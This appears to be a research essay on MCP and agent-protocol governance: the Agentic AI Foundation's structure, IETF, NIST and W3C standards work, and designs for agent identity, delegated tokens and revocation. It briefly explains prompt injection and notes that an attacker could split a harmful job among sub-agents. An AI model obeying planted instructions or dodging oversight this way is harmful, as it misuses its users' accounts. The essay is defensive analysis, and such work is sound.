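The early movers benefited from the change at once, even while many of their customers still used old clients. GitHub could stop writing to a database each time a client connected and reading from it on every request. Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, says the new kit shrank its software package by about 83%. In Farrell and Saloner's model of an installed base, by contrast, the first users of a new standard bear most of the burden.

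A safety feature may not spread so easily. If MCP required proof that a person had approved each purchase, server owners would have to check and store it, while much of the benefit would go to customers and investigators. The quick response in July is good evidence that a popular protocol can still change when the change saves its largest users money, but it is weaker evidence about changes that would raise their costs.

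The makers of large clients could force some upgrades. If Anthropic set a date for dropping the old version, the owners of servers in Claude's directory would have a strong reason to update. Google Cloud gave customers three months, from 30 April to 30 July 2026, to move from one of its interfaces for managing MCP servers to a replacement. But Google owned that service, which made it easier to shut down than a protocol that other companies' programs use. A client maker that drops old servers also takes tools away from its own users, so it will probably wait until few people need them.

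The official kits reduce the work of upgrading. Priyadarshini (2026), in *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions*, warns that old and new programs cannot talk to each other, while GitHub reports that most server developers need to change nothing to stay connected. Both are right, because the old and new messages are incompatible but the kits can handle both. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a single server using the fourth version of FastMCP, a popular toolkit, answers old and new clients without changes to the developer's own code.

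This compatibility also means that owners have no urgent reason to rewrite servers that still work with every client, and old clients may remain in use for years. As happened with TLS in browsers, supporting an old version can expose people to attack even if their own software is up to date. A server that accepts both versions of MCP therefore has to apply its security checks equally to both.

Some servers need more than a kit upgrade. Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, expects modest updates for servers that only look things up, but recommends careful planning for those that depend on sessions, browser state or long-running jobs. Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* sorts servers into categories ranging from a simple kit upgrade to a full redesign. One option is to leave the server unchanged and put a program in front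 of it that translates the new messages into old ones.

### Models as converters

AI models might make lock-in much weaker than it was for earlier software. A model can read a protocol's documentation and write most of the code to support it. If that turns a week of a programmer's work into an hour, a new protocol no longer has to be much better to justify switching. Stein found that most new MCP servers already showed signs of AI assistance by February 2026, which suggests that developers do work this way.

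Samuele Marro and Philip Torr go further in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025). They argue that because agents can translate between data formats and operate interfaces made for people, a company will struggle to lock in customers by refusing to support a common standard. For example, if a restaurant's supplier offers no MCP server, the restaurant's agent could fill in the supplier's web form.

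In the simplest version of this, the model translates every message, which is slow and never completely reliable. If a model converts 99.9% of messages correctly, a job with 100 tool calls still has nearly a one in ten chance of at least one error. Agora, a protocol from a group that included Marro and Torr, reduces the problem. Agents use ordinary language for unusual requests, but for frequent exchanges they agree on a written format and have a model write a program to handle them. People can test that program once and then run it without the model.

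Translation by a model makes it easier to leave a protocol, but helps less with making one safer. Like any converter, the model cannot supply an approval that nobody recorded, and it may invent one if the new format requires the field. A model can write a software update for an abandoned server, but someone who controls the server still has to install it.

Agents can also work without a tool protocol. An agent with access to a terminal can run an existing program by typing its commands, and can read the built-in help text to learn how. It can also write a short script that, for example, checks the stock of forty ingredients and orders any that are running low, without the model deciding on each one separately. Both methods work with software that predates MCP, so developers who dislike a change in the protocol can use them instead.

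They also lose some of the places where a company can apply safety rules. A command typed in a terminal usually runs with all the permissions of the user's account, while a tool server can limit the agent to searching the inventory. The manager might approve, just once, a script that then places thirty orders. If a safety rule in MCP is too much trouble, some developers will move to the terminal, where the rule doesn't apply. That is a reason to make such rules easy to follow, and to put some controls in the systems that agents act on, such as the supplier's order limits.

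### Old servers and old permissions

Many existing servers may have no one to update them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 that pointed to a usable GitHub address for their source code, 2,548, or about 15%, led to a page that no longer existed, even though the oldest entries were less than a year old. About 59% of all the servers had published only one version. Neither figure measures neglect exactly, because some single-version servers were new or finished, and an owner can move code without abandoning it. The registry also doesn't record how many people use each server, and abandoned servers that nobody uses would do little to hold back a change.

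The servers that do change cause a different problem. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one and found that about half had changed what they advertised. In 370 cases the server kept its registered name but moved to a different host, and the protocol does not notify clients that have already installed it. A company that approved a server by name may therefore be sending its data to a machine it never checked. The move may be harmless, but the approval was for the old host, and nothing prompts anyone to review it.

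Existing login methods are also hard to replace. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap from August, existing servers rely on API keys that users paste in and on refresh tokens, which let a client renew its access for a long time without asking anyone. MCP's authorisation rules are designed for a person with a browser who can give consent, but more and more requests come from agents running on their own. The maintainers want to give each agent its own identity and have it pass narrower permissions to any agents it starts. Publishing the new rules will not cancel the keys already in use, so each company will have to find them, issue replacements and check that nothing stops working.

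Other old assumptions are built into equipment that updating the kit does not change. Stacklok tells companies to search their configurations as well as their code for leftovers, such as rules that always send a given client to the same copy of a server. The July revision may create new assumptions of this kind. A gateway can now read the `Mcp-Method` header and allow only the operations on its owner's list. This is a useful safeguard, but if the maintainers later add an operation for requesting or withdrawing approval, every such gateway will block it until someone updates the list.

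## Who sets the standards, and when formal bodies should step in

MCP can gain an operation for requesting or withdrawing a person's approval only if its lead and core maintainers accept it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these maintainers each work for one of the eight companies that are the Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members. Formal standards bodies have also started working on agents, but none can tell MCP's maintainers what to do.

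### Eight companies and one shared seat

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) lists its three founding projects: MCP, the agent-building framework Goose from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a convention for giving instructions to coding agents. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, but it remained a separate project there until the Agentic AI Foundation accepted it in August 2026, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports. Papers that place both protocols in the foundation from the start are wrong about A2A.

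Organisations join the foundation at one of four levels. The eight platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. The charter caps platinum membership at eight, and the same eight companies have filled the places since the launch. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the platinum fee as $350,000 and the tier as "Not Available".

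All the gold members together have one seat on the board, and silver and associate members have none. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold and 79 new silver members in February. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) added another 4 and 27 in May, which brought the total membership to 190 organisations. Bucknall and colleagues compare the rules with those of two similar funds, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running cloud services, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a toolkit for building AI models. Under each set of rules, the members who joined in those two rounds would have this many seats:

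| | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 gold members | 1, shared with any other gold members | 3 | 7 |
| 106 silver members | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects. Only platinum members have representatives on it, one each, though the foundation records the committee's meetings and lets anyone watch. The foundation's board has set up seven working groups, including one on identity and trust and another on observability and traceability.

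Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the founding projects, so for the foundation's first three years each of them can also veto a change to the charter, a new policy, a higher cap on platinum members or an additional project. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the cap nor the vetoes in the other two funds.

MCP kept its own hierarchy when Anthropic donated it to the foundation, so the foundation's board does not decide what goes into the protocol. Anyone can contribute, and active contributors can become maintainers. Above them, six core maintainers have the final say on technical matters, and two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over the project. The lead maintainers serve for life, and the rules include no way to remove them and allow only them to propose rule changes.

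Other projects with a similar structure have more checks. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer without a fixed term, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Contributors to Kubernetes, a CNCF project for running software across many machines, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Some of the people who might act as a check on MCP's maintainers are maintainers themselves. One of its lead maintainers chairs the foundation's Technical Committee, and a core maintainer is the co-chair.

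Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could use this position to block a feature that helps competitors or leave out a security measure that their employers do not want. The paper does not claim that anyone has done so. Anthropic's refusal to change how clients start local servers is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because LangChain and Microsoft took much the same view. Still, the foundation has no published policy on such conflicts, so it is hard for outsiders to tell an engineering judgement from a commercial one.

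### The case for a small group

A few people can decide quickly and keep the parts of a protocol consistent with one another. MCP's governance rules give coherence as the reason for limiting the number of core maintainers while the project grows. The maintainers have also moved quickly, adding authorisation four months after the first release and removing sessions in July 2026. A body that needed wide agreement might have debated removing sessions for years.

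Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated control could even help security, because the people in charge can prioritize a safety feature without persuading every vendor. This matters for a feature like compulsory proof of approval, which server owners would have little reason to agree to in a body that works by consensus.

But the same few people can just as easily decide against a safety feature, or never get round to adding it. A2A's maintainers, for example, left most security controls voluntary in version 1.0. Keeping the group small makes a strict rule possible, but whether the group adopts one depends on what its members and their employers want.

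The three-year vetoes are the only rules with an end date, even though supporters could also argue that the arrangement only needs to last while MCP is growing quickly. Contributors who object can copy the code and start a rival protocol, but it would need large backers, and many of the likely ones already support MCP through the foundation.

### Leaders chosen by lottery

Anyone can join an IETF working group. The IETF has no formal membership and reserves no seats for governments. The chairs of each group judge when it has reached rough consensus, often by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal.

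Each year the IETF draws ten people at random from a pool of active contributors to form its Nominating Committee. People who have attended three of the last five meetings qualify for the pool. The committee fills the leadership posts, including seats on the steering group that gives standards their final approval. If twenty eligible people sign a petition to recall a leader, the IETF chooses a recall committee by a similar lottery. That committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote.

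| | MCP | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who has the final say on a specification | Core maintainers, under the lead maintainers' ultimate authority | The steering group, after rough consensus in a working group |
| How leaders get their posts | By invitation | Through a committee drawn by lot |
| How long they serve | Lead maintainers, for life | Mostly two years |
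| How contributors can remove them | No procedure | Petition, then a three-quarters vote of a committee drawn by lot |

Critics say that large companies dominate the IETF anyway, because they pay staff to take part full-time "as individuals". Researchers found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. That concentration is fairly mild for voluntary work, and far more people share influence than in MCP. The objection about employers is more serious than the one about concentration. Others have described a confrontational working style that keeps non-profit organisations away. The restaurant's owner would probably have as little influence over a specification at the IETF as in MCP, but ordinary contributors at the IETF can at least replace leaders who ignore them.

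### How agents reached the IETF's agenda

IETF participants held a series of side meetings about agents in 2025, and one in Montreal that November drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. The meetings clashed with the official schedule, and few people could follow them all. Farrel (2026), in *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, therefore requested a "birds of a feather" session to compare the efforts. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss possible new work. The request ruled out forming a working group or choosing between proposals.

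In *AI Protocols*, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) presented a plan at the catalist meeting on 18 March 2026 (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, 2026). The plan covered long-lived sessions between agents, tightly limited access tokens, and keeping a human in the loop. An earlier post by one of the plan's proponents, *Agentic AI communications* (IETF, 2026), used a restaurant booking as an example. The person should be able to choose a table, cancel the booking or confirm a payment, though the post also raises the question of whether standard confirmation requests would tire people out.

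The plan changed before the next meeting. Under the draft charter that Raggett (2026) circulated in January, the group would use existing protocols such as A2A as a baseline. By June, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for a new session called "agentproto", instead proposed a new protocol for sessions and a framework for combining it with existing identity and permissions tools. The request treats MCP and A2A as neighbouring projects and no longer lists human approval as a separate item.

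Agentproto was one of three sessions on agents at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. The news site Forkast reports that the IETF declined to set up a working group on how agents discover one another, although participants had already written twelve drafts. The third session, on secure collaboration between agents, also ended without a working group.

### The votes of 23 July

After two hours of presentations and argument, the chairs of the agentproto session asked eight questions. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these answers:

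| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
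| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These figures need caution because the minutes are a draft, which a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides. The polls are also not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists.

The answers also seem to conflict. Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group "with this charter", but more than three-quarters rejected the charter's scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "not correct" as "not complete". Some people probably wanted a group and expected to fix its scope later. Others wanted a smaller scope, and the poll results don't show how many held each view.

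Forty-two people offered to implement the protocol, and more than three times as many offered to write or review drafts. The chairs added the implementation question during the session, and only 110 people answered it, compared with 210 for the question on forming a group. Forty-two implementers would be plenty if they included the teams behind widely used agents, but a show of hands doesn't show who would build the protocol. OSI's history illustrates the risk of writing specifications before there is software that implements them.

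### Act now or wait

The proponents argued that agents were spreading across the internet and would fragment into incompatible systems without shared protocols. Suhas Nandakumar, who spoke as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own messaging method and many with security gaps. Weiqiang Cheng wanted working groups so that the IETF could keep pace with outside communities. On this view, each year of delay adds custom connections that someone will later have to replace.

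Grace Rachmany suggested that the same variety could be the early experimentation any new field goes through. She also asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Her question is difficult for the proponents because agents are changing quickly. One of their main proposals was to standardize sessions, and five days later MCP's maintainers published a revision that removed sessions.

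Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that the problem needs a new protocol. He may be right, because "session" refers to two different things here. MCP's maintainers removed the information a server stored about each client, while the proponents mainly wanted to track one job as it passes between companies, devices, text and speech. But Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, who already manage context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on top of an IETF one, and the minutes record no direct answer.

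Stephen Farrell (not the economist Joseph Farrell) made the clearest case for waiting. He argued that when agents delegate to one another in a chain, information about who permitted what builds up, and nobody has yet shown that software can handle it safely. He suggested that the IETF wait for others to produce a proof of concept before filling the remaining gaps. Cullen Jennings, another proponent, agreed that some uses may not be possible with reasonable security today, but saw this as a reason to do the work at the IETF, where people examine security closely.

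Several speakers wanted something in between. Ted Hardie wanted a narrower protocol for passing context between the parties to a job. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of basic elements that agents need but lack, such as an identifier that travels with a job and simple rules for passing it on. He noted that companies already use such identifiers among their own services, but that this does not work in open networks. The broken trace in the restaurant's basil order is an example of this problem.

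Participants raised the safety properties mostly to point out that they were missing. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit months later needs a lasting record of who owned the agent. The draft charter left identity to other IETF groups, which work mainly on short-lived credentials. Pamela Dingle said that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour altogether, and wanted the protocol at least to carry signals to help applications detect misuse.

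### After Vienna

Before the vote could lead to a working group, the participants still had to revise the scope on the mailing list, and the IETF's steering group then had to approve a charter. The official responsible for the area promised a new list, and the IETF minutes include a request for a call for comments with a fixed deadline to keep the work moving. The participants had less than four months before the next meeting, which the IETF (2026) scheduled for the week of 16 November in San Francisco. It is unclear whether they agreed on a charter by then.

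Even with a charter, the group could not change MCP. According to the chairs' slides for the IETF session, it can refer to MCP and A2A and coordinate with them, but "cannot direct" them. Cooperation is possible, because someone from MCP had already proposed an edit to the charter. But none of the proponents' employers named in the request and the minutes is a platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation, so the people most eager to write an IETF protocol are mostly not the people who control the existing protocols.

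### NIST collects evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical guidance that are usually voluntary for companies. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which NIST published on 17 February 2026, sets out three pillars of work: supporting industry-developed agent standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, helping communities build and maintain open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity.

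The initiative therefore works with protocols such as MCP rather than proposing a rival. NIST also says it aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make it harder for other countries to see the results as neutral.

So far the initiative has mainly produced requests for comment and summaries of the responses. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agents' identity by 2 April. It also planned sessions from April to hear what prevents particular industries from using AI. The cybersecurity centre that handled the identity paper received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). In August the centre described problems it was already seeing, such as people giving agents too many of their own credentials, and it later published a summary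 of the feedback.

Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of work. He said most respondents preferred to adapt existing standards, though a smaller group wanted more radical change. NIST is now looking for baseline requirements for telling agents from people and for establishing who delegated authority to an agent. Galluzzo also warned against asking people for consent so often that they stop paying attention.

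The consultancy Meta Intelligence claims that NIST will publish an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026. NIST's launch announcement doesn't mention this plan, and the consultancy's list of pillars differs from NIST's. NIST did promise further guidelines, so a profile is possible, but this evidence is too weak to base a schedule on.

### W3C, ITU, ISO and China

Other formal bodies are at an earlier stage or working on neighbouring problems:

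| Body | Status |
|---|---|
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | A community group on agent protocols, open to anyone, which has not produced a formal standard |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Has started developing standards specifically for AI agents |
| ISO, with the IEC | General AI standards that also apply to agents, including the one on logging |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Has started developing standards for AI agents |

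The W3C group looks quiet. Its mailing list carried four messages in June 2026 (W3C, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from June 2026*, 2026). Three were meeting notices, including one for a meeting the organisers cancelled, and the fourth announced a draft on agents' identity. Members may work off the list, but this is far less activity than at the IETF.

Chinese companies are also working through the IETF. Five of agentproto's nine proponents listed addresses at Alibaba, China Mobile or Huawei. All eight platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation are American, which may give Chinese companies another reason to prefer the IETF, which does not sell memberships. However, Alibaba also told the Vienna session that it was deploying MCP.

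*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than we might expect with so many bodies involved. For example, one IETF group is working on how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content, and another on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. Neither overlaps much with MCP. The second could be useful for agents, because it would give websites a more reliable way to identify them than a self-assigned name.

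### What formal bodies can still decide

Formal bodies control many of the standards that agent protocols are built on, though they cannot add a required field to MCP or make the owner of an old server upgrade. MCP's authorisation uses OAuth, so if the IETF's OAuth group agreed on a way to limit a token to one order of forty kilos, MCP's maintainers could adopt it instead of designing their own. Companies that start new protocols also rely on OAuth. In October 2026 Meta and the software company Sierra announced one for consumers' personal agents, and according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, its sessions use OAuth and let customers choose between read-only and write access.

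However, a standard can come from a formal body and still be unsafe for agents. Dynamic Client Registration is an IETF specification, and it left most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested open to attack. In Vienna, Kathleen Moriarty said people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents.

Formal bodies are more useful when several protocols need the same feature. Suppose the restaurant's owner withdraws the agent's permission while the supplier's agent is still arranging the order. Notice of the withdrawal has to reach the supplier over A2A, the warehouse over MCP, and perhaps a bank over a payment protocol. MCP's maintainers can define only the MCP part. Since August, the Agentic AI Foundation has been able to coordinate A2A and MCP, but the protocols of Visa, Mastercard and Meta are outside it. A formal body could define one notice that all of these protocols carry.

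This has worked before with MCP's `traceparent` field, which comes from a 2020 W3C standard written for ordinary web services. The standard was small and did one job, and programmers already had software for it when MCP's maintainers decided to standardize the field's name. No one had to persuade them to adopt a complete framework.

Law and government purchasing can also give companies reasons to follow formal standards. Companies that follow a European standard for logging can gain a legal presumption of compliance, which no foundation can offer. If US agencies required agents to meet NIST's eventual baseline, vendors seeking government business would have a reason to comply. Judging by the federal mandate for HTTPS, purchasing rules would probably have a limited effect on small developers.

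The IETF could also take over MCP itself, as it did with Netscape's encryption layer. This would give contributors the recall procedure that MCP lacks. But the lead maintainers would have to support the transfer, and they would give up their authority and much of their speed.

Formal bodies therefore have good reason to start now on small elements that existing protocols lack, such as a lasting identifier for an agent's owner or a common notice of revocation. Farrell's advice to wait for a proof of concept is sounder for chains of delegated permission, because a standard could make an unsafe design permanent. A working group can still meet to compare prototypes before it commits to a text, but the people who run MCP and A2A need to take part, or the group may produce a good specification that nobody uses.

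## Building safety properties in before the interfaces settle

Safety properties get harder to add as an interface settles only if they depend on agreement between organisations. A common revocation notice, for example, protects nobody until the supplier, the warehouse and the bank all recognise it. A company that installs a better filter against malicious instructions, however, is safer the same day, whatever other companies do.

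### Which properties need agreement

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish measures that change an agent itself, such as training it to follow its user's instructions, from shared systems and protocols outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure. They compare the two approaches to driver training and traffic lights. Traffic lights, unlike driver training, work only if everyone agrees what the signals mean.

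The same distinction can be applied to the safety properties of an agent interface:

| Property | Who has to act | What happens if one company acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's operator and everyone who deals with the agent | Others ignore the identifier |
| Delegated authority | Whoever issues the permission, every agent in the chain and the final service | The limit disappears at the next company |
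| Revocation | The same parties | The permission ends only in the company's own systems |
| Linked records | Every company that keeps a log | The trace stops at the company's boundary |
| Asking a person before an action | The host application | It works |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | The model's maker and the host application | It works |

In prompt injection, a model follows text in a web page or a tool's reply as if its user had written it. Whether the attack succeeds depends mainly on how the maker trained the model and what the host application lets the model do next. The protocol carries a harmful reply in the same format as a harmless one. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tools. A tool's description explains how to call it but can't guarantee that a particular call is authorised or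 safe, so companies also need controls in the host application.

The makers of models and host applications can improve defences against prompt injection later without changing the protocol's messages or relying on the owners of Stein's 19,388 published servers. But every program that ignores a field for delegated authority leaves a gap, and developers write more such programs each week. Designers therefore need to build in identity, delegated authority, revocation and linked records before the interfaces become standards, but can keep improving resistance to prompt injection afterwards.

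Prompt injection may still be the more urgent problem, since a planted instruction could empty an account tomorrow. Shared limits also help when a model's defences fail, because an agent with permission to spend $60 can lose at most $60. Human approval belongs partly in each group, because an application can ask for its user's approval on its own but needs a shared format to prove the answer to another company.

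Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might start with measures that help even if hardly anyone else adopts them. Their examples are oversight layers, which detect risky actions and let someone step in, and rollbacks, which undo an action. This is sensible advice for a company already running an agent, but if every company follows it, the measures that depend on wide adoption will come last, when they are hardest to add.

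### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers that each refer to one running instance of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. Two restaurants may use the same software and model, but each has its own instance. An identifier can link to the person or company responsible for the agent, and to certificates, which are statements by an auditor or someone else about how the agent behaves.

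In an MCP request, an identifier might look like this (the field names are invented):

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/agentId": {
    "instance": "https://kitchen.example.com/agents/81f3",
    "responsibleParty": "https://registry.example.org/r/2290",
    "certificates": ["https://auditor.example.net/c/5520"],
    "signature": "MEUCIQD..."
  }
}
```

The signature has to cover the whole request, or another program could copy the block into its own messages. `responsibleParty` points to a registry rather than naming the party. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

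An OAuth token does some of this, but only for one service. It can't connect an agent's activity at the supplier with its activity at the bank, or connect a sub-agent with the agent that created it. An attacker could exploit this by splitting a harmful job among several sub-agents so that each part looks harmless.

Certificates are harder to get right than identifiers, and a field for certificates would not ensure that they are sound. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

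### The paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre

A February 2026 draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It covers five areas: telling agents from people, authorising agents, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from.

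The standards they are considering include MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across several systems. The paper raises questions about how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to a person's approval, and whether the information that identifies it should last longer than one task. It doesn't choose a message format.

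Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, two of the paper's four authors, went further in a later post, NIST's *Back to the Future*. They point to methods that companies could combine:

- **Rich Authorization Requests** replace a broad permission such as "place orders" with a detailed one, for example "buy ingredients for up to $100 before eleven o'clock".
- **Transaction Tokens** carry the details of a permission from one program to the next, so that each can receive narrower rights than the last.
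- **Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession** makes the client prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project ("SI" stands for super intelligence) would start with agents inside businesses, where the owner has more control, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The restaurant could therefore use the eventual guide for its own inventory, but would get less help with an unfamiliar supplier's agent, where agreement matters most. According to the project page, NIST was still seeking comments in November 2026 to help develop a project description.

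### A hundred dollars, delegated and withdrawn

Suppose the restaurant's manager lets `kitchen-manager` spend up to $100 on ingredients before eleven. The agent keeps $40 for its own purchases and asks the supplier's agent to buy basil for up to $60. The supplier's agent reserves stock at the warehouse and will charge the restaurant's bank. At half past nine, the manager withdraws the permission.

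The supplier's agent might hold a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.restaurant.example",
  "sub": "manager-4417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://supplier.example/agents/basil",
    "act": { "sub": "https://kitchen.example.com/agents/81f3" }
  },
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "exp": 1791198000,
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "grant": "g-7",
    "purpose": "fresh basil",
    "limit": "60.00 USD"
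  }
}
```

`iss` is the authorisation server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that may accept it, and `exp` is the time it expires. The outer `sub` is the person who gave permission. `act` names the agent now acting and, nested inside, the agent that delegated to it. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses `sub` and `act` this way and adds `agentic_ctx` for limits on the agent. The three entries inside `agentic_ctx` are made up for this example.

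Raut's text is an individual draft that the IETF hasn't approved. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, explain that the existing OAuth standard allows one `act` inside another but has no common rules for extending, disclosing or checking the resulting chain. The bank can read both agents' names without knowing whether the supplier left out a third. Prasad and colleagues propose six sets of rules, which suggests that nobody has settled on a method.

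The token also can't limit total spending to $100. If `kitchen-manager` still holds its original token for $100 after it delegates $60, the two agents could spend $160 between them. To enforce the limit, either the authorisation server must replace the original token with one for $40, or the bank must keep a running total for grant `g-7` and check every payment against it.

The simplest way to make the withdrawal take effect is to issue tokens that expire quickly, but with ten-minute tokens the supplier's agent could keep buying for almost ten minutes. If the supplier's own authorisation server issues further tokens without checking with the restaurant's, these delays add up, so no token should outlast the one it came from. The bank could instead check with the restaurant's authorisation server before each payment. The withdrawal would then take effect almost immediately, but payments would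 stop whenever that server was down.

The authorisation server can also send out a notice. If it relies on each agent to pass the notice on, one agent that has shut down will break the chain. The server should therefore contact every party directly, which means it has to learn of each delegation when it happens. The parties would need the following:

| Party | When the manager gives permission | When the manager withdraws it |
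|---|---|---|
| Manager | A screen showing the agent, the limit, the deadline and whether the agent may delegate | What the agents have already spent, and who hasn't confirmed the notice |
| Restaurant's authorisation server | The manager's decision, then a report of each delegation | The manager's withdrawal |
| `kitchen-manager` | A token for $100, replaced by one for $40 when it delegates | The notice, with an instruction not to delegate again |
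| Supplier's agent | A token for $60 and an address where it can check the permission | The notice, with the time of withdrawal |
| Warehouse | An identifier that links the reservation to the permission, without the manager's name | A request to release the stock |
| Bank | The limits and a way to verify the tokens | The notice, before it makes another payment |

If the supplier's agent pays for basil at 9:30:20 and receives notice of the withdrawal at 9:30:40, the companies still have to decide who bears the cost. A contract can settle that, but only if the logs record the times of the withdrawal, the payment and the notice's arrival.

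Revocation stops further spending, but recovering money already spent requires a rollback. Chan and colleagues warn that merchants may resist rollbacks because they can't plan around orders that customers might reverse. Easy refunds could also lead users to watch their agents less carefully. The manager may also want to cancel only part of the job. At the IETF's July session on agent protocols, supporters of a new protocol gave the example of a business traveller who cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, according to the minutes. A notice that contained only `g-7` would cancel both.

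### How much the existing protocols contain

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro checked five protocols against a list of six governance features. They included MCP, A2A and IBM's ACP, as well as the Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft for registering agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They gave each protocol two points for every feature it fully supported and one for every feature it partially supported.

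| Protocol | Features with partial support | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Membership, audit | 2 |

None of the five protocols fully supported any of the features, and all five lacked voting, the preservation of dissent and human escalation. Kang and Diponegoro use "human escalation" to mean rules for when and how a decision must go to a person. In their example, five agents judge whether a system meets compliance rules, and the question goes to a vice-president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6.

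These scores are a weaker measure of safety than they appear. Kang and Diponegoro drew the features partly from parliamentary procedure and theories of collective decision-making because they were studying groups of agents that make decisions together. A single agent buying basil doesn't need a voting procedure. Only human escalation and audit resemble the safety properties of an agent interface, and the list omits delegated authority and the revocation of permissions.

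The scoring is also strict, and not always consistent. It counts only what a specification contains, not what developers can build on top. The study defines partial support as covering some of a feature's requirements. MCP lets a server ask the user a question but has no rule about when to do so. That looks like partial support for escalation, yet MCP scored nothing for it. For audit, A2A's tracing extension earned no points, while MCP earned one partly because its sessions keep track of a connection, a feature its maintainers removed the following month.

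Kang works for DoiT International, a cloud-services company, and the paper gives no affiliation for Diponegoro. The paper doesn't promote a product, but it argues that the field needs a new governance layer and that researchers should propose designs soon, so Kang and Diponegoro have some professional interest in finding a large gap. But anyone can check their scores against the public specifications. In their analysis, none of the five protocols sets conditions for involving a person or guarantees that someone can reconstruct a decision from the records. ERC-8004's records are tamper-evident, but only because they are stored on a blockchain.

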